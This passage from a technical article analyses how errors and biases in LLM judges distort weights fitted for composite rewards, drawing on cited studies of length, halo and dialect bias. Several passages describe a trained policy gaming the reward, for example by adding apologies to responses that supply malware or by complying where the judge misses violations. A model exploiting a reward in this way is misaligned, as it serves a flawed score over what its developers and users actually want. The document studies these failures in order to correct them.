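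Among responses that this judge marks as declining, 97% of those with an apology really decline, compared with 79% of those without. Among responses it marks as not declining, the figures are 21% and 3%. In both groups, a real refusal is 18 percentage points more likely when the response has an apology. A real refusal is worth 2 points, so the apology gets a fitted weight of 0.36.

This improves the predictions on the fitting data, but in training the policy can add an apology to any response, including one that supplies the malware. Under the same judge, a real refusal raises the expected reward by 1.27, and an apology alone raises it by more than a quarter of that amount. Apologies still raise the reward if people mildly dislike them (β₂ = −0.2), so the optimizer pushes the policy toward behavior people don't want.

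The misplaced credit grows as reliability falls. In this example, the irrelevant apology outweighs declining when λ is below 0.4. That is not unusually low for paired comparisons, where every quantity refers to the difference between two responses. The 0.90/0.90 judge has a reliability of 0.64 on single responses at 50% prevalence, but only 0.26 on pairs whose true labels correlate at 0.8. If differences in apologizing and declining also correlate at 0.5, declining gets a weight of 0.42 and the apology 0.79.

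Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that when one of two variables is measured accurately, the spurious association keeps getting stronger as the other becomes less reliable. Westfall and Yarkoni had reported that false findings peak at moderate reliability, which would suggest that a somewhat better judge can make things worse, but Zoh, Thomas and colleagues traced that peak to an assumption that both variables are equally unreliable. Easily judged criteria, such as apologies, length or formatting, are therefore suspect when they accompany one that is hard to judge.

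A significance test on the apology's weight doesn't protect against this error. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that an irrelevant variable passes a 5% test 25% of the time with 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8 for both measures. At a reliability of 0.4 it passes 76% of the time, and both rates rise with more data.

### When noise really does only shrink effects

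Many people believe that noise only shrinks effects. This is true of a criterion's own weight in a least-squares fit when the judge misreads only that criterion, does better than chance, and has error rates that depend only on the criterion's true label. The other weights also change unless their criteria are uncorrelated with the misjudged one. When the judge misreads several criteria, each weight is certain to shrink by its own factor only if neither the true labels nor the errors are correlated across criteria. Few sets of criteria for chatbot responses could meet that condition.

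van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, list the exceptions for epidemiologists. Even nondifferential error in a control variable can bias the effect of interest in either direction, and so can errors in several variables at once. Fong and Tyler reach a similar conclusion for classifier outputs. Shrinkage is guaranteed only if the predictions are unrelated to the regression's residual and the prediction errors are unrelated to the accurately observed covariates. Otherwise a researcher knows neither the direction nor the size of the bias.

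In *Random measurement error*, Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018) added random noise to one variable at a time in a model of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, using records of 7,395 patients with vascular disease. Noise in diastolic blood pressure made systolic pressure look less dangerous than in the original data. Noise in the ankle-brachial index, which compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm, made systolic pressure look more dangerous. Diastolic pressure and the index both had negative weights, but their correlations with systolic pressure were 0.65 and −0.17. The formula gives the shift in b₂ the same sign as ρβ₁, so it predicts both directions correctly, even though the researchers used a survival model rather than a linear regression.

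In Bradley-Terry and other logistic fits, misjudging one criterion can change the weight of another even when the two are unrelated. Suppose a criterion has a weight of 2 and the judge answers at random on it. The true difference between the two responses is +1 in a quarter of pairs, −1 in a quarter and 0 in the rest. A second criterion, independent of the first and perfectly judged, has a weight of 1. When only one response meets this second criterion, it should win 73% of the time, all else equal. Averaged over the differences on the first criterion, which the judge can't detect, it wins 67% of the time, so the second criterion's fitted weight is 0.71. Preferences that the judge's answers can't explain act as extra randomness in people's choices, which shrinks every weight, on top of any credit that moves between criteria. The least-squares formulas are only an approximation here. For a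 single variable, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* cites a result by Kuha that the usual attenuation factor works approximately when effects are small to moderate or the error is small.

### One impression, several verdicts

So far, we have treated the judge's mistake on one criterion as unrelated to the other criteria. Psychologists have known since Thorndike's work in 1920 that human raters don't behave this way. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) defines this halo effect as the influence of an overall evaluation on the ratings of individual attributes.

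Suppose the judge treats an apology as a sign of refusal, so that an apology makes a "declines" verdict 16 percentage points more likely whether or not the response declines. The judge's accuracy rises from 92% to 96%, because apologies and refusals tend to occur together, but the apology's fitted weight falls from +0.36 to −0.09. Adding an apology still raises the expected reward by 0.21 points, because it also raises the expected score on declining by 0.16 × 1.89, or about 0.30. A developer who looked only at the apology's weight would wrongly conclude that the reward discourages apologies. The error is still nondifferential in this example.

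A third property, such as a stern tone, may also push both verdicts in the same direction. The table shows the fitted weights when the judge assesses both criteria with a reliability of 0.7, the true labels have a correlation of 0.5, and the true weights are 2 and 0.

| Correlation between the two errors | Fitted weight, true weight 2 | Fitted weight, true weight 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.31 | 0.36 |
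| 0 | 1.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.47 | −0.12 |

Two opposing effects act on the irrelevant criterion's fitted weight. Because the true labels are positively correlated, a yes on that criterion is evidence that the important one is truly met, which raises the weight. Because the judge's errors are also positively correlated, the same yes is evidence that the judge's yes on the important criterion may be an error, which lowers the weight. With equal reliabilities, the effects cancel when the errors are exactly as correlated as the true labels. In general, the balance depends on the reliabilities, both correlations and the true weights, so a developer who knows only that the judge has a halo effect can't predict which way a weight will move.

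If the halo comes from an impression of overall quality, the error is probably also differential, because people prefer good responses for reasons no criterion captures.

### Features built by multiplication

Mu and colleagues classify each proposition with a separate prompt, but combining the resulting probabilities into class features links the errors again. In a simplified version of their rules, an ideal refusal declines without being judgmental or complying, a less good one declines judgmentally, and an unacceptable response complies. Suppose the grader correctly assigns a clean refusal a 0.95 probability of declining, 0.05 of using judgmental language and 0.05 of complying. Multiplying the relevant probabilities for each class and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.90 for ideal, 0.05 for less good and 0.05 for unacceptable.

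If the grader misreads only the refusal, giving 0.05 for declining, the ideal class drops to 0.46 and the unacceptable class jumps to 0.51, even though the grader still scores compliance near zero. Rescaling causes the jump, because the other products have become very small and the total must still be 1. This one mistake substantially changes the proposition's own column and two class columns, and the errors in those columns are mathematically linked. Classes also raise a problem that a single yes/no label doesn't have. Van Smeden and colleagues note that random misclassification among more than two categories can exaggerate the effects of some categories and shrink those of others.

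Multiplication also moves credit from combinations to their parts. Suppose people award 2 points to a response that both declines and offers an alternative, and nothing for either alone. The two properties are independent, each occurs in half of responses, and the 0.90/0.90 judge errs on them independently. The chance that a property is truly present is 0.1 + 0.8A, where A is the judge's answer, so the expected rating is

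2 × (0.1 + 0.8A₁)(0.1 + 0.8A₂) = 0.02 + 0.16A₁ + 0.16A₂ + 1.28A₁A₂

The fitted weight of the combination falls from 2 points to 1.28, and each part gains a weight of 0.16 points that people never awarded. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* similarly reports that random error generally biases the coefficients of such product terms toward zero, while the coefficients of single variables can move in either direction.

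### Judging each criterion in its own call

If one impression affects a judge's scores on several criteria, an obvious remedy is to ask about each criterion separately. The most direct test is an audit of 12 language models that scored Brazilian student essays on five competencies. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo as the average correlation between a judge's scores on different competencies, after a statistical model had removed the effects of essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty. Halo ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 when the judge gave all five scores in one call. For the six cheapest judges, scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the median from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell in five of the six.

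This evidence is encouraging but limited. The test was exploratory, and the measure detects correlation that the model can't account for, which isn't quite the same as correlated departures from true labels. The measure also depends on which raters are included. The same human raters showed a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analyzed them alone and 0.36 to 0.59 alongside the language models. In the joint analysis, the human raters' halo was generally at least as large as the language models', so human labels may share some of the problem.

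Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three language models judge nine sets of human-labeled responses, both one criterion at a time and with the whole list at once. Judging the criteria separately cost about 1.8 times as much for two of the models and 1.2 times as much for the third. The choice did not change their main conclusions about accuracy, but they did not measure whether separate judging made a judge's errors on different criteria of the same response less correlated. Giving each criterion to a different model may not reduce that correlation much. When a cheap classifier made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

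Separate calls can't stop credit from moving between criteria whose true labels are correlated, and they don't always bring a weight closer to the truth. In the table above, reducing the error correlation from 0.5 to 0 raises the irrelevant criterion's weight from 0.00 to 0.24. But they do make the bias follow a known formula, which a developer can apply after estimating the reliabilities and correlations from human labels.

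## When the judge also supplies the preferences

In most of the examples so far, people chose the better response and the judge only assessed responses against the criteria. Many developers also have a language model choose the better response, because its verdicts cost far less than people's. Errors can then affect the preferences as well as the judgments on the criteria. These two kinds of error have different effects, so it is easiest to start with perfectly judged criteria and unreliable preferences.

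### Labels that flip at random

Suppose the judge records the wrong winner in a share e of comparisons, regardless of what the responses contain. Response A is recorded as the winner if people prefer A and the label is right, or if they prefer B and the label is wrong. If the responses differ by x on a criterion with weight β, adding the two cases gives

P(A recorded as winner) = e + (1 − 2e) × σ(βx)

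When βx is small, σ(βx) is close to ½ + βx/4, so the recorded probability is close to ½ + (1 − 2e)βx/4. A fit that ignores flips therefore gives a weight of about (1 − 2e)β. With e = 0.2, small weights shrink to about 60% of their true size. Large weights shrink by a greater proportion, as they did with misjudged criteria. On a yes/no criterion considered alone, a weight of 1.5 becomes 0.80, a weight of 4 becomes 1.32, and no fitted weight can exceed 1.39, the log-odds of an 80% win rate.

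Random flips in the preference labels shrink all small weights by about the same factor, unlike errors in judging the criteria. A reward made up only of criteria with small weights therefore still ranks responses almost correctly. The shrinkage matters more when developers add the weighted sum to a reward model's score, because the criteria then count for too little relative to that score.

### Estimating the flip rate from the choices

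Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the Dependent Variable in a Discrete-Response Setting*, proposed a modified likelihood that corrects for such flips. Their model has two error rates, one for each true outcome. In comparisons, the two rates are equal if the label A is assigned at random, which gives the formula above. The fit then replaces σ(βx) with e + (1 − 2e)σ(βx) as the probability of each recorded choice, and searches for the β and e that make the data most likely.

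The error rate e can be estimated from the data because, as one response's advantage grows, its true chance of winning approaches 1, but its chance of being recorded as the winner approaches only 1 − e. The method requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1, which here means e must be below one half. Above that, the labels would be wrong more often than right.

Hausman reports that, in simulations, misclassifying as few as 2% of outcomes can cause significant bias. In survey data on job changes, the modified likelihood gave estimates that 6% of people who had kept their jobs were recorded as changing them, and that 31% of job changers were recorded as staying. The correction changed many coefficients by large amounts. A second method, which didn't assume a particular probability curve, gave estimates of 4% and 40% for the two rates.

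The estimates depend on the shape of the curve because flips and weak preferences can produce the same win rate. Suppose that responses meeting a criterion win 69% of comparisons with otherwise equal responses that don't. This could result from a weight of 0.80 with no flips, 1.5 with 20% flips, or 3.7 with 30% flips. More comparisons on a single yes/no criterion can't distinguish these explanations, but adding a second criterion of equal weight can. A response that leads on both should win 83% of the time with no flips and 77% with 20% flips. This test works only if the two preferences add up as the model assumes.

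Developers can avoid the problem by estimating e separately, for example from human checks, and treating it as known. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this approach for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The corrected loss for each pair is

[(1 − e) × loss with the recorded label − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

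The corrected loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the loss on correct labels. The same formula works for a Bradley-Terry fit. Dividing by 1 − 2e magnifies sampling noise, without limit as the flip rate e approaches one half.

Assuming that labels were flipped when they weren't also distorts the fitted weights. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared several corrections on simulated Bradley-Terry data. It measured error as the distance between the fitted and true weights, divided by the length of the true weight vector. With 20% of labels flipped, a standard flip-rate correction by Copas had an error of 0.289. When the correction wrongly assumed that some labels were flipped, its error was 0.311.

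### Flips that favor long answers

A judge that favors long answers makes most of its mistakes when the better response is the shorter one. If this bias adds b to the log-odds of the longer response, then

P(A recorded as winner) = σ(w × difference on the criteria + (β + b) × difference in length)

where β is now people's own weight on length. The fit returns β + b, and nothing in the recorded choices separates the two. Suppose people don't care about length and b is 0.5, so the longer of two otherwise equal responses wins 62% of the time. As with attenuation, more data doesn't help: with 100,000 such comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the length weight runs from 0.49 to 0.51, although the correct value is zero.

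The correction for random flips makes this worse. If a developer assumes e = 0.2, the spurious length weight grows from 0.50 to 0.87, because the correction assumes that random flips reduced a stronger preference to the 62% win rate. Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, found the same problem when they checked survey data on food stamps against administrative records of who had received them. Corrections that wrongly assumed errors were unrelated to the explanatory variables increased the bias in every case they examined.

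Bias can also shrink the other weights. If the judge picks the longer response regardless of other criteria in 20% of comparisons and chooses as people would in the rest, the length weight is 0.41 instead of zero, and small weights on other criteria shrink by about a sixth.

Leaving length out of the regression doesn't remove the bias, because the fit then attributes length's effect to criteria that are more common in long responses, such as "offers an alternative". Including length in the fit and dropping its weight from the final reward is usually better, although this also discards any real preference people have about length. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) takes a more flexible approach and trains a neural network to estimate, from the content of each pair, how likely its label is to be flipped. Such a model still needs assumptions about true preferences, because a biased judge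 and a real taste for long answers can produce the same choices.

### How biased recent judges are

To test for length bias, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of responses that people had already compared and had a model shorten the better response and lengthen the worse one. They kept the pairs where a stronger model still agreed with the human choice. The edits reversed 11.2% of the verdicts Claude 3.7 Sonnet had originally gotten right, compared with 30.5% for o4-mini and 66.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, though all three are now old models.

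A judge may change its verdict at random, so not all of these reversals show bias. Random changes should go from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. Across the 12 cues that Zhou and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a net loss of 22% of all verdicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the counts were 384 and 291, a net loss of 2%.

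The direction of the bias also varies between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges favored padded responses, scoring +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero is neutral. Claude favored the shorter response, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was close to neutral, at −0.04. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on math answers and found a similar split. One model based on DeBERTa, a small older language model, picked the correct answer 84% of the time when it was the wordy one and 50% when it was the concise one. A Llama-based model from AllenAI picked the correct answer 56% of the time when it was wordy and 81% when it was concise.

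*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias. All 21 of its judges had a measured bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. The paper used a single grading prompt and one fixed way of measuring length differences, and it cautions against generalizing the result. The studies measure different things, so none of their figures can serve directly as b in the formula above. A developer has to measure b with the same judge, prompt and kind of response that they will use to collect the preferences.

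These biases also appear to have a stable source inside the models. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activations of three open models on answers with and without irrelevant cues, such as added words or a fake citation. The cues shifted the activations in consistent directions. Adding such a shift reproduced the biased scores on clean answers, and subtracting it largely restored the original scores on answers with cues.

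### One judge on both sides of the fit

When the same judge labels the criteria and chooses the preferred response, one mistake can affect both. If the judge misreads a blunt refusal as judgmental, it may mark the "judgmental" criterion as met and also prefer the other response. The labeling error is then differential, so the criterion's fitted weight does not necessarily shrink.

Suppose the judge gives overall scores. Rescale its answer on a criterion as in the previous section, so that the answer equals the true label plus an unrelated error. Let w be the effect of the true label on the overall score, assumed to match people's weight, and let g be the effect of the judge's error. With reliability λ, least squares gives

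fitted weight = λw + (1 − λ)g

If the error has no effect on the overall score, g is zero and the weight shrinks as before. If the judge reacts to an imagined flaw exactly as it does to a real one, g equals w and the fitted weight is correct. The weight is too large when g exceeds w in magnitude. A halo effect can cause this, because the bad impression behind an imagined flaw also lowers the overall score. With λ = 0.64, w = −0.5 and g = −2, the fitted weight is −1.04, about twice the true one. With the same λ and g, a criterion people don't care about (w = 0) still gets a weight of −0.72.

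In the extreme case, the judge chooses winners by adding up its own answers on the criteria. The regression then recovers the judge's weights however bad those answers are, even if J is zero. Held-out comparisons won't reveal the problem, because the same judge labels them. They measure how well the fit predicts the judge, which is useful only as far as the judge's choices match people's.

Using a different model for the preferences helps if the two models make different mistakes. They may not, since the language models in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests often gave the same wrong answer.

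### Weights fitted to a judge's own choices

*JudgeProfile*, published in September 2026, is the largest study of such fits. It collected 50,013 response pairs from 17 public sources and had 21 language models choose the better response in each. The models also compared each pair on 87 attributes, such as correctness, warmth and verbosity. They judged each attribute in a separate call, then repeated the call with the responses in reverse order. An answer counted as +1 or −1 only if it favored the same response both times, and otherwise as 0.

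The study then fitted a logistic regression for each judge, using the judge's answers about attributes to predict its overall choices. The main analysis left out two small models that picked the second response about 80% of the time. For the other 19 judges, the regressions predicted 82% of choices on held-out pairs. *JudgeProfile* also compared the choices of all 21 judges with the labels that came with the datasets, and average agreement was 66.48%. Although the two figures cover slightly different sets of judges, the gap shows that a regression can describe a judge well without describing the preferences the judge stands in for.

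*JudgeProfile* next kept the attribute answers fixed and fitted new weights to the outside labels, separately for each judge and dataset. Average agreement on held-out pairs rose to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Much of the gain came from one dataset, RM-Bench, where agreement rose from 65% to 94%. The study had sampled RM-Bench pairs in which the correct response was plain and the wrong one elaborate, so style alone was almost enough to identify the correct response. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points instead of 5.49.

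Part of the gain may also come from averaging out noise. The original figure came from one overall verdict per pair, in one order, while the reweighted figure combined 87 comparisons made in both orders. One could separate the two effects by applying the weights fitted to each judge's own choices and checking the results against the outside labels.

Reweighting sometimes discarded useful information. On JudgeBench, a set of hard questions with checkable answers, average agreement fell by 2.35 points, and agreement for the strongest judge, Kimi K3, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Presumably, a weighted sum of coarse comparisons identifies the right answer less reliably than working out which answer is right.

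For the outside labels, nine of the 17 sources used human preferences, six used benchmark answers, and two, Nectar and UltraFeedback, used AI preferences. The more verbose response matched the label 79% of the time in Nectar but only 27% of the time in another dataset, PPE Best-of-K. Some of this difference comes from how each dataset's pairs were chosen, but any length bias in Nectar's AI labeler would still carry over into weights fitted to its labels.

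### Different priorities or different noise?

*JudgeProfile* concludes that judges mostly agree on how responses compare on individual attributes but weight those attributes differently. When two of the 19 judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that both had answered consistently. The judges' fitted weights had an average correlation of only 0.609.

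The agreement figure depends on that consistency filter, which kept only 22% of the attribute comparisons in such pairs. With one reading per attribute and no filter, judges agreed about as often on attributes (76.5%) as on winners (76.7%). Agreement was lowest on some of the attributes that mattered most to the judges' choices. The table includes all 21 judges but covers only pairs of judges that chose different winners.

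| Attribute | Agreement | Comparisons both judges answered consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 89.2% | 13.6% |
| Strategy quality | 68.4% | 21.6% |
| Final-answer correctness | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% | 14.8% |

Attenuation could therefore explain some of the differences in weights, if some judges record an attribute less reliably than others. *JudgeProfile* fitted the weights on separate halves of the data and got very similar results, with reliabilities of 0.911 to 0.986. This rules out only sampling error, because noise would shrink a weight just as much in both halves.

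*JudgeProfile* also simulated judges that all had the same weights. The refitted weights had a correlation of 0.944, far above the observed 0.609. However, the simulation generated each judge's choices from its recorded attribute answers, as if those answers were exactly what the judge had acted on, so it left out the measurement error in question.

The shared-attribute fit is a better test. *JudgeProfile* replaced each judge's attribute answers with the majority answer of all 19 judges and refitted the regressions that predict each judge's choices. Every regression then had the same inputs, so noise in one judge's answers could no longer make its weights differ from the others'. The correlation between judges' weights was still only 0.575, and the regressions predicted choices almost as well as before (82.0% compared with 82.2%).

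This answers the objection about recorded answers, but judges may perceive the responses differently when they choose a winner. Suppose two judges give correctness the same weight, but each relies on its own view of which answer is more correct. One judge's view matches the majority answer 95% of the time, and the other's matches it 70% of the time. In a simple least-squares fit on the majority answers, with each answer coded as +1 or −1, the first judge keeps 90% of its weight and the second keeps only 40%. The judges would seem to have different priorities, although they differ only in how well they recognize a correct answer.

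Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Judges often disagreed about strategy quality and final-answer correctness, and the weights of these two attributes were among those that varied most between judges. The weight of harmfulness also varied widely, even though judges rarely disagreed about it. This is evidence against the explanation, but it is weak because so few comparisons passed the filter.

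*JudgeProfile* includes one test that doesn't rely on fitted weights. It selected cases in which two judges had consistent answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. Different priorities could cause this, but so could random variation in the overall choice, which each judge made only once and in one order. When the study required 40 shared attributes instead of 20, the disagreement rate fell to 7.5%.

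The results make it likely that judges' priorities differ, but they don't show by how much. A better simulation would give all judges the same weights, generate their choices from one set of attribute readings and fit the weights on a second, independent set. If the fitted weights varied as much in the simulation as in the real data, noise alone could explain the variation. Repeating the overall choices in both orders would show how much of the remaining disagreement is random.

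## When the judge errs more on some kinds of content

A judge's sensitivity, specificity and J are averages over everything it scores. A judge that does well on malware requests may do much worse on veiled threats, or on text in Telugu or African American English. If a composite reward gives a criterion the same weight for all content, that weight has a different effect in each category.

Take the criterion "supplies content it should have refused", and let w be the size of its penalty. As before, meeting a criterion changes the expected reward by its weight times J. In category g, violating therefore costs an average of

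effective penalty in category g = w × J_g

Suppose w = 2, and complying with the request earns 1.2 extra points from the helpfulness model. Where J is 0.9, complying loses 1.8 points, so refusing scores 0.6 higher overall. Where J is 0.5, complying loses only 1.0 point, so it scores 0.2 higher than refusing. The two options score equally when J is 1.2/2 = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the policy to refuse in the first category and comply in the second, although the designers wanted refusals in both. Unequal error skews behavior systematically, because the policy moves toward whatever the rest of the reward favors where the judge is weakest.

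The size of the split depends on how hard the developers optimize. They usually penalize the policy for drifting from its starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of refusing by exp(advantage of refusing / β). If the starting model refuses half the time, a β of 1 gives refusal rates of 65% and 45% in the two categories, and a β of 0.1 gives 99.8% and 12%. These figures assume that the policy can't learn which violations the judge misses. If it can, J falls further as training proceeds.

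### Which false alarms cancel

Training compares a response with other responses to the same prompt, or with the average reward for that prompt. Suppose a prompt mentions an overdose, and the judge wrongly flags 30% of clean responses to it, whatever their wording. At w = 2, every clean response loses 0.6 points on average, so none gains an advantage over another.

These false alarms can still change the difference in reward between clean and violating responses. A judge that already flags 98% of violations can hardly flag more, so any extra false alarms reduce J. If the false-alarm rate on a sensitive topic rises from 5% to 40%, J falls from 0.93 to 0.58 and the effective penalty falls from 1.86 to 1.16. In the example above, that is just low enough for complying to earn the higher reward. So an oversensitive judge can make a policy less safe on the topic that triggers the false alarms.

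False alarms don't cancel out when they depend on something that differs between responses to the same prompt. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of clean responses in standard English and 30% of those in a dialect, writing in the dialect lowers the average reward by 0.5 points, and the policy learns to avoid it. The same applies to topic when the policy can choose it. For example, a policy asked about drug safety can give accurate facts about doses or change the subject. If the judge tends to flag any mention of doses, changing the subject gets a higher reward.

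In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on getting audio-capable models to refuse harmful requests, annotators who couldn't see the judge's answers labeled 500 responses. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones as unsafe because of surface cues about the topic, giving it a J of 0.85. A flat refusal probably contains fewer such cues than a careful, safe answer, so a reward based on this judge would favor refusing.

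Phrasing can trigger false alarms too. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested judges on replies that stopped after an opening such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide". One judge gave these empty replies an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1, although its instructions classed them as harmless.

### How uneven error becomes differential

Judge error that varies by category is differential when the category also affects people's preferences and the fit omits it. If the judge misses more violations in long responses but people don't care about length, the error is not differential, because the judge's answer doesn't help predict their preferences once the true label is known.

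Suppose half of responses are informal, and people rate those one point lower. Judgmental language doesn't affect their ratings, so its weight should be zero. It occurs in 20% of responses of either style, and the judge catches 90% of it. However, the judge's false-alarm rate is 5% on formal responses and 20% on informal ones. Informal responses then make up 61% of those the judge flags and 46% of the rest. Flagged responses therefore have lower ratings on average, and judgmental language gets a weight of −0.15. If people rated informal responses one point higher instead, the weight would be +0.15, and the reward would encourage judgmental language. Adding informality to the fit as a separate criterion brings the weight back to zero.

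If the category belongs to the prompt, its direct effect on preferences cancels between the two responses. The error can still become differential if people care more about the criterion in some categories than in others. Suppose judgmental language lowers a response's score by 3 points in conversations about self-harm and by 1 point elsewhere, the two kinds of conversation are equally common, and half of the responses in each are judgmental. With true labels, a single pooled weight would have a size of 2. With a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal and whose J averages 0.7, the size is 1.4 if J is the same everywhere, 1.2 if J is 0.5 on self-harm and 0.9 elsewhere, and 1.6 if J is 0.9 on self-harm and 0.5 elsewhere.

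Farahat's job postings are a real example of an omitted category. The language model tended to catch remote jobs when a short posting mentioned remote work at the top, and to miss them when a long posting mentioned it once. Long postings tended to be for better-paid jobs. Within groups of otherwise similar postings, the remote jobs that the model missed paid about 8% more than those it caught, and the uncorrected estimate of the pay gap was nearly 40% too low. When Farahat kept the number of misses in each group but chose the missed postings at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared. Knowing the error rate in every category is not enough to correct the estimate if errors within a category are related to the outcome.

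The toxicity classifier Perspective was 92% accurate, but its errors were related to the outcome in one of the regressions that TeBlunthuis and colleagues ran. That regression used toxicity to help predict whether a comment disclosed race or ethnicity. The correlation between such disclosure and being wrongly flagged as toxic was only 0.121, but with Perspective's labels the regression failed to detect a direct relationship between likes and disclosure. In their other regression, toxicity was the outcome, as preferences are in a reward fit. Here, Perspective's labels produced a small negative effect of likes that was absent with human labels. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that such errors can bias an estimate in any direction.

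Even small errors in the outcome can distort a fitted weight, including when they average zero overall. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), on using language models in place of survey participants, gives a simple case with two groups of equal size. If the model scores one group δ/2 too high and the other δ/2 too low, its errors average zero, but the estimated difference between the groups shifts by δ. A judge that scores standard English slightly too high and dialect slightly too low would shift a fitted dialect weight in the same way.

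A more accurate annotator doesn't guarantee a less biased estimate. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial in which the true treatment effect was 1.0. Using an annotator with random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Using a more accurate annotator that undercounted adverse events only among treated patients gave an estimate of 0.37.

### Error by type of harm

In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) had 20 language models classify 2,123 conversations with the companion chatbot Replika as harmless or as one of eight kinds of harm. Manipulation seemed hardest to identify. No model's precision on manipulation (the share of conversations it labeled as manipulation that were labeled correctly) exceeded 75%, while all but one model reached at least 80% on sexual behavior. Individual models also misclassified between 3% and 90% of harmless conversations as harmful.

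These figures probably overstate the differences in J between categories, because precision is lower for rarer categories even if the judge is equally good at identifying each one. Sexual behavior made up about 48% of the conversations, while manipulation was rare.

The false-alarm rates are also inflated. Before anyone labeled the conversations, Ren and colleagues kept only those that at least four of six screening models had flagged as unsafe, so most of those models had wrongly flagged every harmless conversation in the benchmark. A single annotator wrote the labels and revised them after seeing the models' predictions, so the labels probably agree with the models too often.

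Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether six judges gave the same verdict on a response after translation. The prompts, in six languages, either concerned violence and related harms or sought advice or decisions in regulated areas such as finance. Chance-corrected agreement on whether a response was safe ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for violence, and from 0.09 to 0.58 among five judges for regulated advice. It was undefined for the sixth, GPT-4o mini, because that model gave every regulated-advice response the same verdict.

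The conclusion that judges are less reliable on regulated advice depends on the correction for chance. Raw agreement was higher on advice than on violence for four of the six judges, because those judges gave nearly every advice response the same verdict. A judge that always answers "safe" is perfectly consistent but has a J of zero. A judge that changes its verdict after a faithful translation must be wrong in at least one language, so inconsistency sets a minimum on its error rate, but a consistent judge can still make any number of errors.

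### Languages and dialects

Most evidence from languages other than English also concerns agreement. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a study by Fu and Liu of five judges in 25 languages. Average agreement was about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was lower in languages with little training data. Reward models still perform worse outside English, according to earlier work cited in *mR3* (2025).

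Developers often can't look up a judge's accuracy in the language they need. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that several studies didn't report reliability by language. One of them judged Arabic using a method validated only in English.

A judge can also make more errors of both kinds in one language than in others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages and found one that over-flagged harmless speech and missed harm in the same language. If sensitivity and specificity each fall from 0.90 to 0.75, J falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Changing the judge's threshold for answering yes can't fix this, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

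Research on dialects has mostly studied African American English (also called African American Language or African American Vernacular English). In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of responses, first in mainstream English and then after rule-based tools translated the prompts and responses into African American English. Every model chose the better response less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. Both responses in a pair were in the same dialect, so a uniform penalty for the dialect would have canceled out. The drop therefore means the models were worse at telling good responses from bad ones in African American English, much like a lower J.

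Mire and colleagues also scored each response in both versions. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, even when the prompt was in African American English. This bias doesn't cancel, because the policy determines the dialect of its responses. It can also enter a composite reward directly. Mu and colleagues' reward, for example, includes an unweighted reward model score.

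The evidence for this preference is weaker on text that people wrote, where six models favored mainstream English, nine favored African American English and two showed no clear preference. These texts were mostly social media posts, which the models scored without a prompt. The translations had problems too, since speakers had rated one tool's output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. A preference for mainstream replies might not be an error. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one that used standard English.

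*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. Eight of ten reward models gave the two versions significantly different scores. On average, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American English on planning problems, by at most a quarter of a standard deviation. All responses to a given question would share this shift, so it should cancel in training. It would matter more if dialect also changed the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers, but the test did not measure this.

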